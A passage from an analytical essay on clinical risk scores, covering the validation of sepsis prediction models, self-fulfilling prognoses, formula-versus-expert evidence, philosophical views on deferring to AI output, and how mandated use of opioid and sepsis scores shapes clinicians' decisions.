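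It is less clear how often the new version warns of sepsis before anyone suspects it. Dutta and colleagues report no drop in AUROC when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But they had dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the earliest culture or antibiotic, so there was little to exclude. When they excluded predictions made after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75. A summary measure of precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed. The fall therefore does not cleanly measure how much the model depends on doctors' suspicion either.

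The AUROC also depends on which patients are compared. About two thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted. They rarely had sepsis and were presumably easy to rank below patients who did. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

Most of these studies judge the model by each patient's highest score, but doctors see alerts one at a time. Tuttle and colleagues also checked, hour by hour, whether a recent high score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. By this measure, the average AUROC was only 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to reduce interruptions, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later warnings. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 with an eight-hour window.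 Only Dutta's team used a locally trained model, and the two teams' methods also differed, so the gap has no single obvious cause.

A model can correctly predict Sepsis-3 in advance and still be slower than a doctor. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) showed 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition, while the median warning at Mass General Brigham was 3.4 hours. The two studies had different patients and may have dated sepsis differently, so these times are only roughly comparable.

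### When acting on the score causes the outcome

Suppose a model predicts that 100 intensive care patients will probably die. With full treatment, 60 of them would die and 40 would live, so the model's positive predictive value would be 60%. If doctors instead withdraw treatment from all 100 and all of them die, that value rises to 100%, even though the model is no better and 40 people have died who could have lived. Nobody can identify those 40 from the records, because every death looks like a correct prediction.

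Retraining the model on those records would make the problem worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model gives the patient a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient does not receive it and dies. After several such deaths, a retrained model puts the chance of survival at 0%. If ECMO improved, the hospital would not find out, because no patient like this would receive it.

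van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out mathematically when this can happen. They call a model and its threshold self-fulfilling if the AUROC is at least as high after doctors start using them as it was before. They call the model harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old treatment policy. A model can be both.

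In one example, a hospital wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

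A hypothetical example shows the effect on the AUROC. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with radiotherapy and 30 without. While everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUROC is 0.60. After the hospital limits radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours, 20 more people die within six months and the AUROC rises to 0.70. The policy widened the survival gap between the two groups, which makes them easier to rank.

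The proofs cover a simple case, in which the model adds one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In that case, if a treatment helps every group and doctors begin to reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the AUROC cannot fall. This holds no matter how accurate the model was on past data, so even excellent external validation would not prevent the harm. But if nobody had received radiotherapy before, the AUROC could also rise because the newly treated patients were living longer. A hospital therefore has to know whom it treated before to interpret the change.

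Checking calibration gives a better warning. In the radiotherapy example, it would show that the model still predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 30% were surviving. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a calibrated model stays calibrated after deployment only if treatment does not change or the change has no effect on the predicted outcome. Their conclusion that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions is too strong, because it could help doctors stop a burdensome treatment that was not prolonging anyone's life. Survival and calibration would stay the same, and patients would avoid the side effects.

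These examples are hypothetical, and it is hard to measure how often real predictions fulfil themselves. But doctors do act on predictions in ways that could make them come true. They use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, and they withdraw life support from some patients with severe brain injuries after tests predict a bad outcome. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* (2024) acknowledges that some patients who died after withdrawal might otherwise have survived. Their deaths would then make the tests look more accurate than they are.

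Patients who stay on treatment despite a poor prognosis offer a partial check on that prognosis. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (2021) reports no unexpected late recoveries among such patients after cardiac arrest. This suggests that the poor prognoses were mostly right, but these patients were not a random sample and may have differed from those whose treatment stopped.

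### When prevention makes a good model look wrong

A warning can lead staff to prevent the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. If staff give those patients extra help and they stay well, the model appears to have been wrong about them.

A model might flag 100 patients as likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure, 60 of whom would develop it under usual care. If staff give all 100 extra treatment and prevent half of those cases, only 30 will develop it, and the model's positive predictive value will drop from 60% to 30%. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might then switch it off and lose the benefit.

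Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When the share of patients receiving the preventive treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent positive predictive value was about 65% too low in relative terms, although the model had not changed. They propose a correction that adds the prevented cases back. In the example above, treatment prevented 30 cases among 1,000 patients, or 3%, and the model flagged 10% of patients:

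corrected positive predictive value = 30% + (3% ÷ 10%) = 60%.

Finding the 3% is difficult because researchers have to estimate how well the treatment works from records in which doctors chose whom to treat. They can never be sure they have accounted for all the doctors' reasons.

Successful prevention could also be used to excuse any model that performs badly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that it might help explain the poor 2021 results for Epic's sepsis model. That explanation is unlikely because, as Kamran and colleagues note, the 2021 study excluded the hospitalisations in which the model could have triggered alerts.

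### Study designs that can tell these effects apart

Running a score silently stops it from influencing care, so predictions can neither cause nor prevent the outcomes used to judge them, but they can still reflect doctors' suspicions. To prevent that, researchers have to discard predictions made after the first sign of suspicion, as Kamran and colleagues did. Orders are an imperfect sign, since a doctor may worry for hours before ordering anything, and some hospitals order lactate tests routinely. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several different signs. To show that a model detected a patient's decline before staff did, they would also ask independent reviewers to judge when the decline became recognisable. The reviewers would see only what was in the record at each moment, without the score or the later outcome.

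A silent test can show that a score is accurate, but not that patients benefit when doctors see it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers give the score to some clinicians or hospitals but not others, and compare their patients' outcomes. In the intensive care example, a trial would reveal 40 extra deaths for every 100 patients marked as unlikely to survive, however precise the model appeared. Balcarcel and colleagues also support such trials, but warn that they are expensive and can take so long that the model may be out of date by the end.

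A trial may find no benefit because the model is poor, because clinicians ignore it, or because the treatment does not work, and the result alone does not show which. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) recommends examining these possibilities separately when researchers use ordinary records instead of a trial. A hospital that has switched on a model still needs to know whether clinicians consulted the output for a given patient, how they responded, and whether the patient received the intended treatment.

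Once a score is in routine use, a hospital can keep checking its accuracy by hiding it for a random sample of patients. Ansari and colleagues object that this could deprive those patients of what has become standard care. That objection is strong if trials have shown that the score helps patients, but much weaker if the hospital adopted it based on its AUROC, because the hospital then doesn't know whether patients are better off with it.

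Developers could avoid part of the problem by predicting what would happen under each treatment option, ideally using data from randomised trials. For the 100 patients in intensive care, such a model would predict a 40% chance of survival with treatment and none without it, which few doctors would read as a reason to withdraw treatment.

There is little evidence that Epic's sepsis model benefits patients. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that it improved outcomes. That study compared patients before and after the original version's alerts began, and the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterward. But it identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no additional patients survived. None of the three 2026 evaluations of the new version measured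 whether it saves lives.

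## When a clinician has good reason to trust a score over their own judgment

A score can be mediocre and still predict better than the doctor reading it. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this argument in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the facts and forms a judgment, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines the facts in the same way every time. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both on the same question, such as which students would do well in training or which prisoners would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

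### Formulas against experts

Later reviews covered far more studies and found the same pattern, with a modest margin. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons from medicine, psychology and related fields. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Formulas still had an advantage over more experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview.

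One reason to trust a score is that it weighs evidence consistently. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the judgments of each of 29 clinicians who had used a personality test to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. Each formula used only that clinician's own way of weighing the evidence, yet most were more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on, because they applied it without lapses. A formula fitted to outcomes has the further advantage that its developers know what happened to thousands of patients, while a doctor who sends someone home may never find out.

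This research supports deferring only to a formula that someone has tested on similar patients. The original Epic sepsis model's early scores at Michigan were no better than chance, so a doctor there had no reason to prefer them to her own impression. When a formula and an expert are equally accurate, as they often were in Grove's review, the reason to use the formula is that it's inexpensive and consistent.

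### The Microsoft study and what it can be used to argue

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without references correctly diagnosed only 22% of the hard cases. Part of the system's lead therefore probably comes from covering more rare diseases than one generalist can remember. The study did not include teams of specialists, who would normally take over such cases.

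*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the simulation works. The researchers converted 304 published cases into exercises that begin with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI system then asks for details, and a language model with the full case file releases only those details. If the real doctors never ran a requested test, the model invents a plausible result. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. MAI-DxO is a single language model that simulates a panel of five doctors, one of whom keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses while another argues against the leading one.

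Physicians reviewed 508 answers from the model that held the file and found none that gave away the diagnosis. But that model has access to the diagnosis when it invents a result, and real results can be misleading in ways that invented ones may not be.

AI also does well on the records of real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on cases from a Boston emergency department. At triage, when the least information was available, the model gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% for a physician. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports less favourable results from a Harvard Medical School study, in which language models were accurate on the final diagnosis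 but worse at listing the possibilities to consider.

A doctor who cites these results as a reason to trust a NarxCare score is relying on evidence about a very different kind of system. MAI-DxO can request details such as a patient's recent travel, but NarxCare has no way to find out why someone saw six prescribers. All 304 hard cases end in a diagnosis, so they can't be used to measure how often a system raises false alarms about people who are well. False alarms are the main problem with Epic's opioid flag. A biopsy or culture can often confirm a diagnosis, but neither can confirm that a patient's risk is 7%.

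Models that classify medical images are closer to risk scores, since they sort fixed data into categories without gathering more information. Mishra's *Black-box AI in Medicine* summarises a 2019 meta-analysis of 25 studies that tested such models on new data. In that analysis, the models' advantage over clinicians shrinks as the comparison becomes fairer.

| Results compared | Models: sensitivity / specificity | Clinicians: sensitivity / specificity |
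|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% / 93.9% | 79.4% / 88.1% |
| Only studies that gave both the same sample | 85.7% / 93.5% | 79.4% / 87.5% |
| Only the best results from each study | 87.0% / 92.5% | 86.4% / 90.5% |

Models have improved a great deal since 2019, but the table still illustrates how "better than doctors" can mean better than the average doctor in the study, and the doctor deciding whether to defer may not be average. Mishra also points out that almost none of these studies measured how accurate a doctor and a model are together, which a hospital would need to know.

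### Theories of authority, tried on one patient

Suppose a 60-year-old man is in hospital two days after a hip replacement. A sepsis score puts his risk at 30%, and the hospital's policy is to start antibiotics at 10%. His doctor finds him cheerful and comfortable, and would have guessed 5%. The hospital has tested the score on its own patients and found it well calibrated.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a legitimate authority's instruction replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh. Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that if someone is more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working the matter out, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons instead of being added to them. On this view, the doctor should replace her estimate of 5% with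 the score's 30%.

A clinician can be right more often by always following a more accurate score than by sometimes overriding it. Suppose her yes-or-no judgments about sepsis are right 70% of the time, the score's are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 38 patients in every 100, and the score will be right for about 24 of those. If she always follows the score, she will be right for about 80 patients. If she follows her own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right for only about 75. To do better than the score, she has to recognise which disagreements she is right about.

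Jennifer Lackey argues against Zagzebski that a person who sets aside all their own reasons has no way to notice when an authority has gone badly wrong. If the laboratory had filed another patient's blood results in this man's record, the doctor's surprise at the score might be the only sign of the error. Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers, whose word is strong evidence to combine with everything else. Her objection has less force against Raz's version, in which an instruction replaces only the reasons that the authority was supposed to have weighed, so a fact left out of the score would still count.

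In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) argue for abandoning the idea of authority when clinicians and AI disagree. They use Arnon Keren's definition, on which an authority's word is a reason to disregard other evidence. They argue that AI output shouldn't have that power, because most medical AI produces one finding among many. They think clinicians shouldn't have it either, because a doctor whose word settles the matter gains nothing from having the system.

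#### Reliability without understanding

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) take a different approach, which they call computational reliabilism. They argue that people can be justified in believing a computer's result without following the calculation if there is good evidence that the process usually gets things right. This evidence can include tests of the software against known answers, checks that results hold up when assumptions change, a record of successful use, and the expertise that went into the design. The hip patient's doctor could therefore believe the 30% without knowing the formula.

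She would still have to ask which patients the score is reliable for. The newer Epic model performed much worse among patients admitted from the emergency department than across all encounters, and neither result is specific to a man recovering from a hip operation.

Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) add that a justified belief does not settle what to do. The doctor may accept that the risk is 30% and still have to weigh the side effects of antibiotics or the man's allergy to the usual one.

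Alex London (2019) defends opaque systems by comparing them to drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. But the comparison sets a higher standard than most scores meet, because a drug trial measures whether patients do better. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm 2023) quotes a group who share London's view and ask for validation that shows better outcomes for patients. None of the 2026 evaluations of Epic's newer sepsis model would meet that standard.

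#### The demand for reasons

Holm disagrees, arguing that validation is often not enough. In an example borrowed from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She and her doctor are supposed to decide together, but the system's high accuracy gives them little to discuss. Holm limits the claim to decisions of this kind and allows that a doctor may sometimes defer to a system because it is accurate.

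But the woman most needs to know how patients like her have fared with each operation, and she could learn that from good outcome data without an explanation of how the software works. Mishra argues more generally that neither shared decisions nor accountability requires explanations from the model.

For the hip patient, an explanation would have a more practical use, which is to show the doctor which readings to check. If the screen showed that his heart rate and breathing rate contributed most to the score, she could check those, though she still wouldn't know whether 30% is right. Holm acknowledges that explanations of complex models can mislead, because they may not reflect how the model actually produced its output, and because a doctor shown a highlighted area of a scan tends to assume that the model relied on the same features she would have. A logistic regression like the original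 Epic model largely avoids the first problem, since anyone with the weights can work out exactly what each reading added to the score.

#### A colleague who cannot be questioned

At this stage, the doctor can use a good estimate of risk without knowing what causes the risk, though she will need to think about causes when she looks for the source of an infection. Kerasidou and Kerasidou's objection that a system offering correlations without causes cannot be a medical authority therefore matters little here.

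Hanhart and Zohar raise a more immediate problem, which is that a clinician can't question a score as she could a colleague. If a colleague had estimated the risk at 30%, she could have asked when he last saw the patient. Human errors also tend to vary from case to case, while a model repeats the same error for every patient of the same kind. They therefore recommend relying on an algorithm without trusting it, by which they mean without relaxing one's checks on it. That is hard on a busy ward, because much of the appeal of a good score is that it saves checking. But because the model's errors repeat, a hospital can find and fix them if someone collects the cases.

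### The broken leg

Meehl recognised an exception to following the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody should keep the 90% estimate, even if the equation is excellent, because it has no input for broken legs.

The hip patient's doctor may have a fact like this. A nurse tells her that the high heart rate and breathing rate were recorded just after a physiotherapist had the man climbing stairs, and that both settled within ten minutes of rest. Nobody has entered the new readings yet. Suppose that, among patients with a score of 30%, such a quick recovery is only a fifth as common in those with sepsis as in those without it. That ratio, 0.2, is the likelihood ratio of the fact. To combine it with the score, she converts the risk to odds, multiplies,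 and converts back:

odds before = 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43

odds after = 0.43 × 0.2 = 0.086

risk after = 0.086 ÷ 1.086 ≈ 8%.

The risk is now below the hospital's 10% threshold, so she has good reason to hold off on antibiotics and check him again soon. She has also made full use of the score. If she had started from her own guess of 5%, the same fact would have lowered her estimate to about 1%, and she might not have gone back to check him.

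The fact has to be strong evidence to change the decision. Any likelihood ratio above about 0.26 would leave the risk over 10%. A ratio of 0.5, for instance, would leave it at 18%, and she should follow the policy. Few doctors know such ratios even roughly, and vivid details are easy to overrate. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and do worse overall than if they had followed it. Meehl's broken leg was an unusually good reason to depart from a formula because it was easy to verify and almost decisive.

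#### Counting a fact twice

Now suppose that the nurse has nothing to report, and the doctor lowers her estimate of the risk because the man has no fever. A normal temperature may well be less common in sepsis, but if the score already uses temperature, the 30% is the risk for patients with his temperature and other readings. Applying a likelihood ratio of 0.2 would count his temperature twice and give her 8%, as before, when the right answer is still 30%.

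Many facts overlap only partly with the score. The man's cheerfulness is not an input, but it is related to his blood pressure and temperature, which may be inputs. On its own, cheerfulness might have a likelihood ratio of 0.2. Among patients with the same score, the ratio might be 0.6, which would reduce the risk only to 20%. She always needs the ratio among patients with the same score, which medical textbooks rarely give.

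The same mistake can make a doctor overconfident that a patient is ill. For example, the original Epic score may rise because she has ordered antibiotics, and she may take the rise as confirmation. The mistake is even easier to make with NarxCare. A doctor reads a list of prescriptions, worries about the number of pharmacies, then sees a high Narx Score and worries more. The score is calculated from the same list, so she learns only how unusual the list is. To avoid this mistake, she needs to know the score's inputs, but not the full formula.

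### What to do when doctor and system disagree

Pozzi and colleagues compare the main proposals using an invented case of a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A well-tested system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker, who is experienced, would give none and watch the patient closely.

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020) consider a dermatologist and a model that are equally confident in different diagnoses. They think it is reasonable for the dermatologist to defer, because the model has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues reply that published claims about AI's accuracy are often inflated, but this reply has lost some force since the Microsoft study appeared eight months later. Their other reply, which still holds, is that this patient has told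 Dr. Parker about bad experiences with blood thinners and a fear of bleeding, and PE-TER has no access to that conversation.

Official guidelines commonly propose the opposite, that the doctor should be able to overrule the system whenever necessary. Pozzi and colleagues object that the guidelines don't explain when overruling is necessary, so a doctor who simply dislikes algorithms could discard good advice. They admit that there are few documented cases of patients being harmed because a doctor did this, and they illustrate the danger with a rollercoaster crash in which staff overruled a computerised safety system.

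Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement": if an AI system contradicts the physician's diagnosis, a second physician must give an opinion. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which neither can do with the software. But an untreated lung clot can kill the patient while the first doctor waits for the second, who may recommend a third option. The rule would also be unworkable for sepsis alerts, because most of them are false.

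Under this rule, cases where the doctor and the score agree also go unexamined. In the earlier example, where the doctor is right 70% of the time and the score 80%, they agree about 62 patients in every 100 and are both wrong about only six of those. That is reassuring if their errors are independent. But if the score rises because the doctor has ordered antibiotics, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. Pozzi and colleagues cite work that calls this kind of shared error "false confirmation".

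Pozzi and colleagues argue that disagreement can be useful and need not always end with a winner. It can prompt a doctor to look for more evidence, repeat a test or consider a treatment she had overlooked. Dr. Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor PE-TER had first suggested. But a compromise could be worse than one of the original options if the patient would bleed on any dose or the clot needs full treatment. Pozzi and colleagues also criticise the guidelines for their lack of direction, yet they reject any standard procedure for handling disagreements, which leaves doctors with much the same problem.

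The argument's most useful advice is to find out what the disagreement is about. The hip patient's doctor disagreed with the score about the evidence, so new readings would do more to settle the matter than a second doctor reviewing the old ones. Dr. Parker may accept PE-TER's prediction about the clot but differ over whether the clot or the bleeding is the worse danger. More accurate predictions could inform that choice, but the patient's priorities matter too.

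## How required use adds weight to a score

The doctors in these examples could decide how much weight to give a score. Many clinicians have less choice, because a law, an employer or an insurer requires them to use one. The requirement gives them a reason to follow the score whether or not it is right.

### Four duties

Required use can mean at least four duties. Suppose a patient's sepsis score rises above the threshold. The hospital may require the nurse only to look at the score. It may require her to record a response, such as a note that she has examined him. It may require her to act, for instance by drawing blood for a culture. Or it may let her decline to act if she justifies her decision, in writing or to a doctor.

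A duty to look at the score is the lightest requirement, and it can help the patient, because a warning that nobody reads is useless. A duty to record the score leaves the decision to the nurse but documents that she knew about it, and anyone reviewing the case will find that record if the patient later dies of sepsis. A duty to act on the score takes the decision away from her. A duty to justify not acting formally leaves the decision with her, but it makes departing from the score harder than following it, because she has to give reasons only when she disagrees.

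None of these duties makes the score more accurate. A nurse can follow a sepsis protocol while believing that her patient doesn't have sepsis. A duty would be some evidence in a score's favour if the institution that imposed it had tested the score first. But the American laws that put opioid scores on doctors' screens mostly concern prescription records and contain little about scores.

### From a database check to a threatened career

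State PDMPs began as databases that prescribers could choose to consult. In 2012 Kentucky began requiring a check before a doctor first prescribes many opioids, and nearly every state now has a requirement of some kind. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, adopted its own rule in 2016. Its staff must check the state PDMP for anyone who receives a controlled drug for more than five days, except in hospice care.

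Requiring doctors to check a prescription database can change what they do. The economists Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey reported in 2018 that signs of opioid misuse among Medicare patients, such as obtaining drugs from many prescribers, fell in states with this requirement. They found no effect in states that had a database but didn't require doctors to check it.

These laws generally require prescribers to check a patient's prescription history, but not a score. In states that use NarxCare, the scores appear on the same screen as the history, so prescribers cannot easily check the history without seeing the scores. In states that use only Bamboo Health's database software, prescribers who meet the same requirement see a list of prescriptions without scores.

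Investigators also search the database. Oliva argues in *Dosing Discrimination* that PDMPs have changed from passive stores of records into systems that rate patients. She describes how law enforcement sweeps the data for "overprescribers", and calls the Drug Enforcement Administration's access unfettered unless a law requires a warrant. A doctor who opens a patient's record may therefore reasonably assume that an investigator could open it too.

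Prescribing controlled drugs without a legitimate medical purpose is a federal crime. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a doctor knew a prescription was unauthorised or intended it to be. That protects doctors who make honest mistakes, but a high score could help a prosecutor argue that the doctor had been warned, especially if the law required the doctor to open the page that displayed it. A licensing board can discipline a doctor without proving a crime. Federal rules also make pharmacists share responsibility for the prescriptions they fill, and most big pharmacy chains use NarxCare, so a patient with a high score may have to reassure both the doctor and the pharmacist.

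#### Contagion

*Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment* (2026), an ethnography, examines how this worry affects everyday care. The researchers interviewed clinicians, observed clinics at several sites, and studied NarxCare's screens and documents. They found that NarxCare presents its scores as "authoritative yet unexaminable". That slightly overstates how opaque the product is, since it has manuals, but few doctors could work through them during an appointment.

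The ethnography also found that NarxCare merges concerns about the patient's overdose, the doctor's liability and harm to society into one number. The published formulas don't measure liability, so the merging must happen when clinicians read the score, knowing who else can see it. The researchers call this contagion, meaning that a patient's score becomes a threat to the reputation and career of the doctor who treats them.

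Clinicians responded by refusing the scores, anticipating them or "domesticating" them, which presumably means fitting them into their own routines and judgments. They could not avoid the scores altogether, but the researchers conclude that NarxCare has not fully turned doctors into enforcers of its scores. Oliva goes further, writing that PDMP risk scoring coerces clinicians into cutting doses, stopping prescriptions and even abandoning patients. Some doctors probably feel coerced, but an ethnography can't show how often that changes a prescription, and nobody had measured NarxCare's effect on prescribing when McElfresh and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2023.

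#### How fear moves a threshold

Fear can change a decision without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose that refusing a patient opioids does 10 units of harm if she would have been fine and 40 units of good if it prevents an overdose. Refusing is then the better choice only if her risk is above

10 ÷ (10 + 40) = 20%.

Her risk is 7%, so the doctor should prescribe. Now suppose that the prospect of explaining this prescription to a licensing board weighs on the doctor as heavily as 7 units of harm to the patient. The doctor's own threshold for refusing becomes

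(10 − 7) ÷ (10 + 40) = 6%,

and the patient goes without pain relief. The doctor can understand the score perfectly and still do this. Better training in statistics would not help, and neither would a better calibrated score, because the error is in how much the doctor's own exposure counts.

The same calculation could favour the patient if doctors faced similar consequences for leaving pain untreated. But a PDMP records the drugs that pharmacies dispense, so it does not show when a doctor refused to write a prescription.

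### Sepsis alerts that arrive with orders

Hospital protocols often require staff to act on an alert. In 2023, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the *Wall Street Journal* about an alert that flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure it was wrong. The patient had leukaemia, which can disturb the white cell count much as an infection does. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and she said she could face discipline if she wrongly overrode the alert. She drew the patient's blood, and the alert turned out to be false.

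A hospital could defend that rule by pointing out that nurses and doctors who are allowed to override a formula tend to do so too often, that a blood test does little harm to most patients, and that untreated sepsis can kill within hours. This defence is weaker when the required action is dangerous.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes such a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse there for 14 years, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to take her to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, and he warned that the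 fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused.

On Hart's account, staff judgment prevailed only because a doctor happened to overhear the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not discuss the case, but a spokesperson said it views AI as one of many tools that support, and do not supersede, its staff's judgment.

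The alert may well have been correct, since a woman with very low blood pressure and a catheter in a large vein could easily have had sepsis. Hart could object without denying this, because he was worried about whether fluids were safe for her, and the score estimated only her chance of sepsis. But the protocol tied fluids to the alert, so the charge nurse treated his objection to the fluids as defiance of the alert.

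A protocol can allow such objections. Medicare's sepsis quality measure normally requires a large, fixed volume of fluid for patients with sepsis and low blood pressure, but a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant can justify giving less by recording the volume and the reason. A bedside nurse like Hart still needs one of them to write the justification.

When alerts are frequent, even a rule that only requires staff to check on the patient can take up a lot of their time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. He estimates that about half are false, and says the rule takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser says that its tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it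 tests and monitors the systems rigorously. If Mitchell is right, his colleagues make about two checks for every real problem, which is a good rate by the standards of sepsis prediction. Epic's newer model produced 24 false alerts for every true one in the hour-by-hour test, so under the same rule staff would make 25 checks for every real problem it flagged.

Hospitals sometimes introduce alerts without saying how staff must respond to them. In 2023 UC Davis Health began piloting BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe says nurses asked how quickly they had to respond to its alerts and got few clear answers. Without a stated duty, a nurse has to guess what a manager would later regard as neglect, and the cautious choice is to answer every alert. UC Davis Health decided not to adopt the device because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing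 monitors.

### The STORM trial

The best evidence on the effect of requiring clinicians to use a score comes from the VHA, which introduced a requirement at different hospitals at random times. Its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) estimates the chance that a patient with an opioid prescription will have an overdose or a suicide-related event in the next year. The model uses the VHA's medical records, including mental health and addiction diagnoses, earlier overdoses, emergency visits and opioid dose. A dashboard shows clinicians the estimated risk as a percentage, a category from "low" to "very high", the patient's risk factors, and measures that might reduce the risk, such as a naloxone kit or a referral to a pain specialist.

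*Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports an estimate that STORM's developers made from 2010 and 2011 records. The 100,000 patients with the highest scores, 8.8% of the total, would include 50.2% of those who went on to have an overdose or suicide event. AHRQ adds that the model would wrongly identify only 7.9% of this high-risk group. That can't be right, because it would mean that more than 90% of the group had an event, and a patient needs a predicted risk of only about 6% to be in STORM's top 5%. The 7.9% is probably the false positive rate, which is the share of patients without an event whom the model flagged. If so, about 12% of the high-risk group had an event.

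In March 2018 the VHA ordered its medical centres to review the case of every patient whom STORM labelled "very high" risk. Each centre had to form a team that included someone from its addiction programme or a mental health clinician. The team had to examine the patient's risks, prescriptions and existing safeguards, consider whether to add more safeguards, and record its review in a standard note. The order did not require anyone to stop a prescription. By contrast, a single prescriber often has to interpret a high NarxCare score without a team.

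#### The same risk with a new label

From April 2018, all 140 medical centres counted a predicted risk above 16.56% as "very high", which covered about the top 1% of patients. The VHA then lowered the cutoff to 6.09%, or about the top 5%, at a randomly chosen half of the centres in February 2019 and at the rest in August 2019. In a stepped-wedge trial like this one, every centre eventually gets the new policy, in random order.

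Chinman, Gellad and colleagues (2019), in *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*, explain that the change was to happen "behind the scenes", without the centres being told. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% could have a lower label one day and be "very high" risk and due for a mandatory review the next, with no change in the patient or the estimate.

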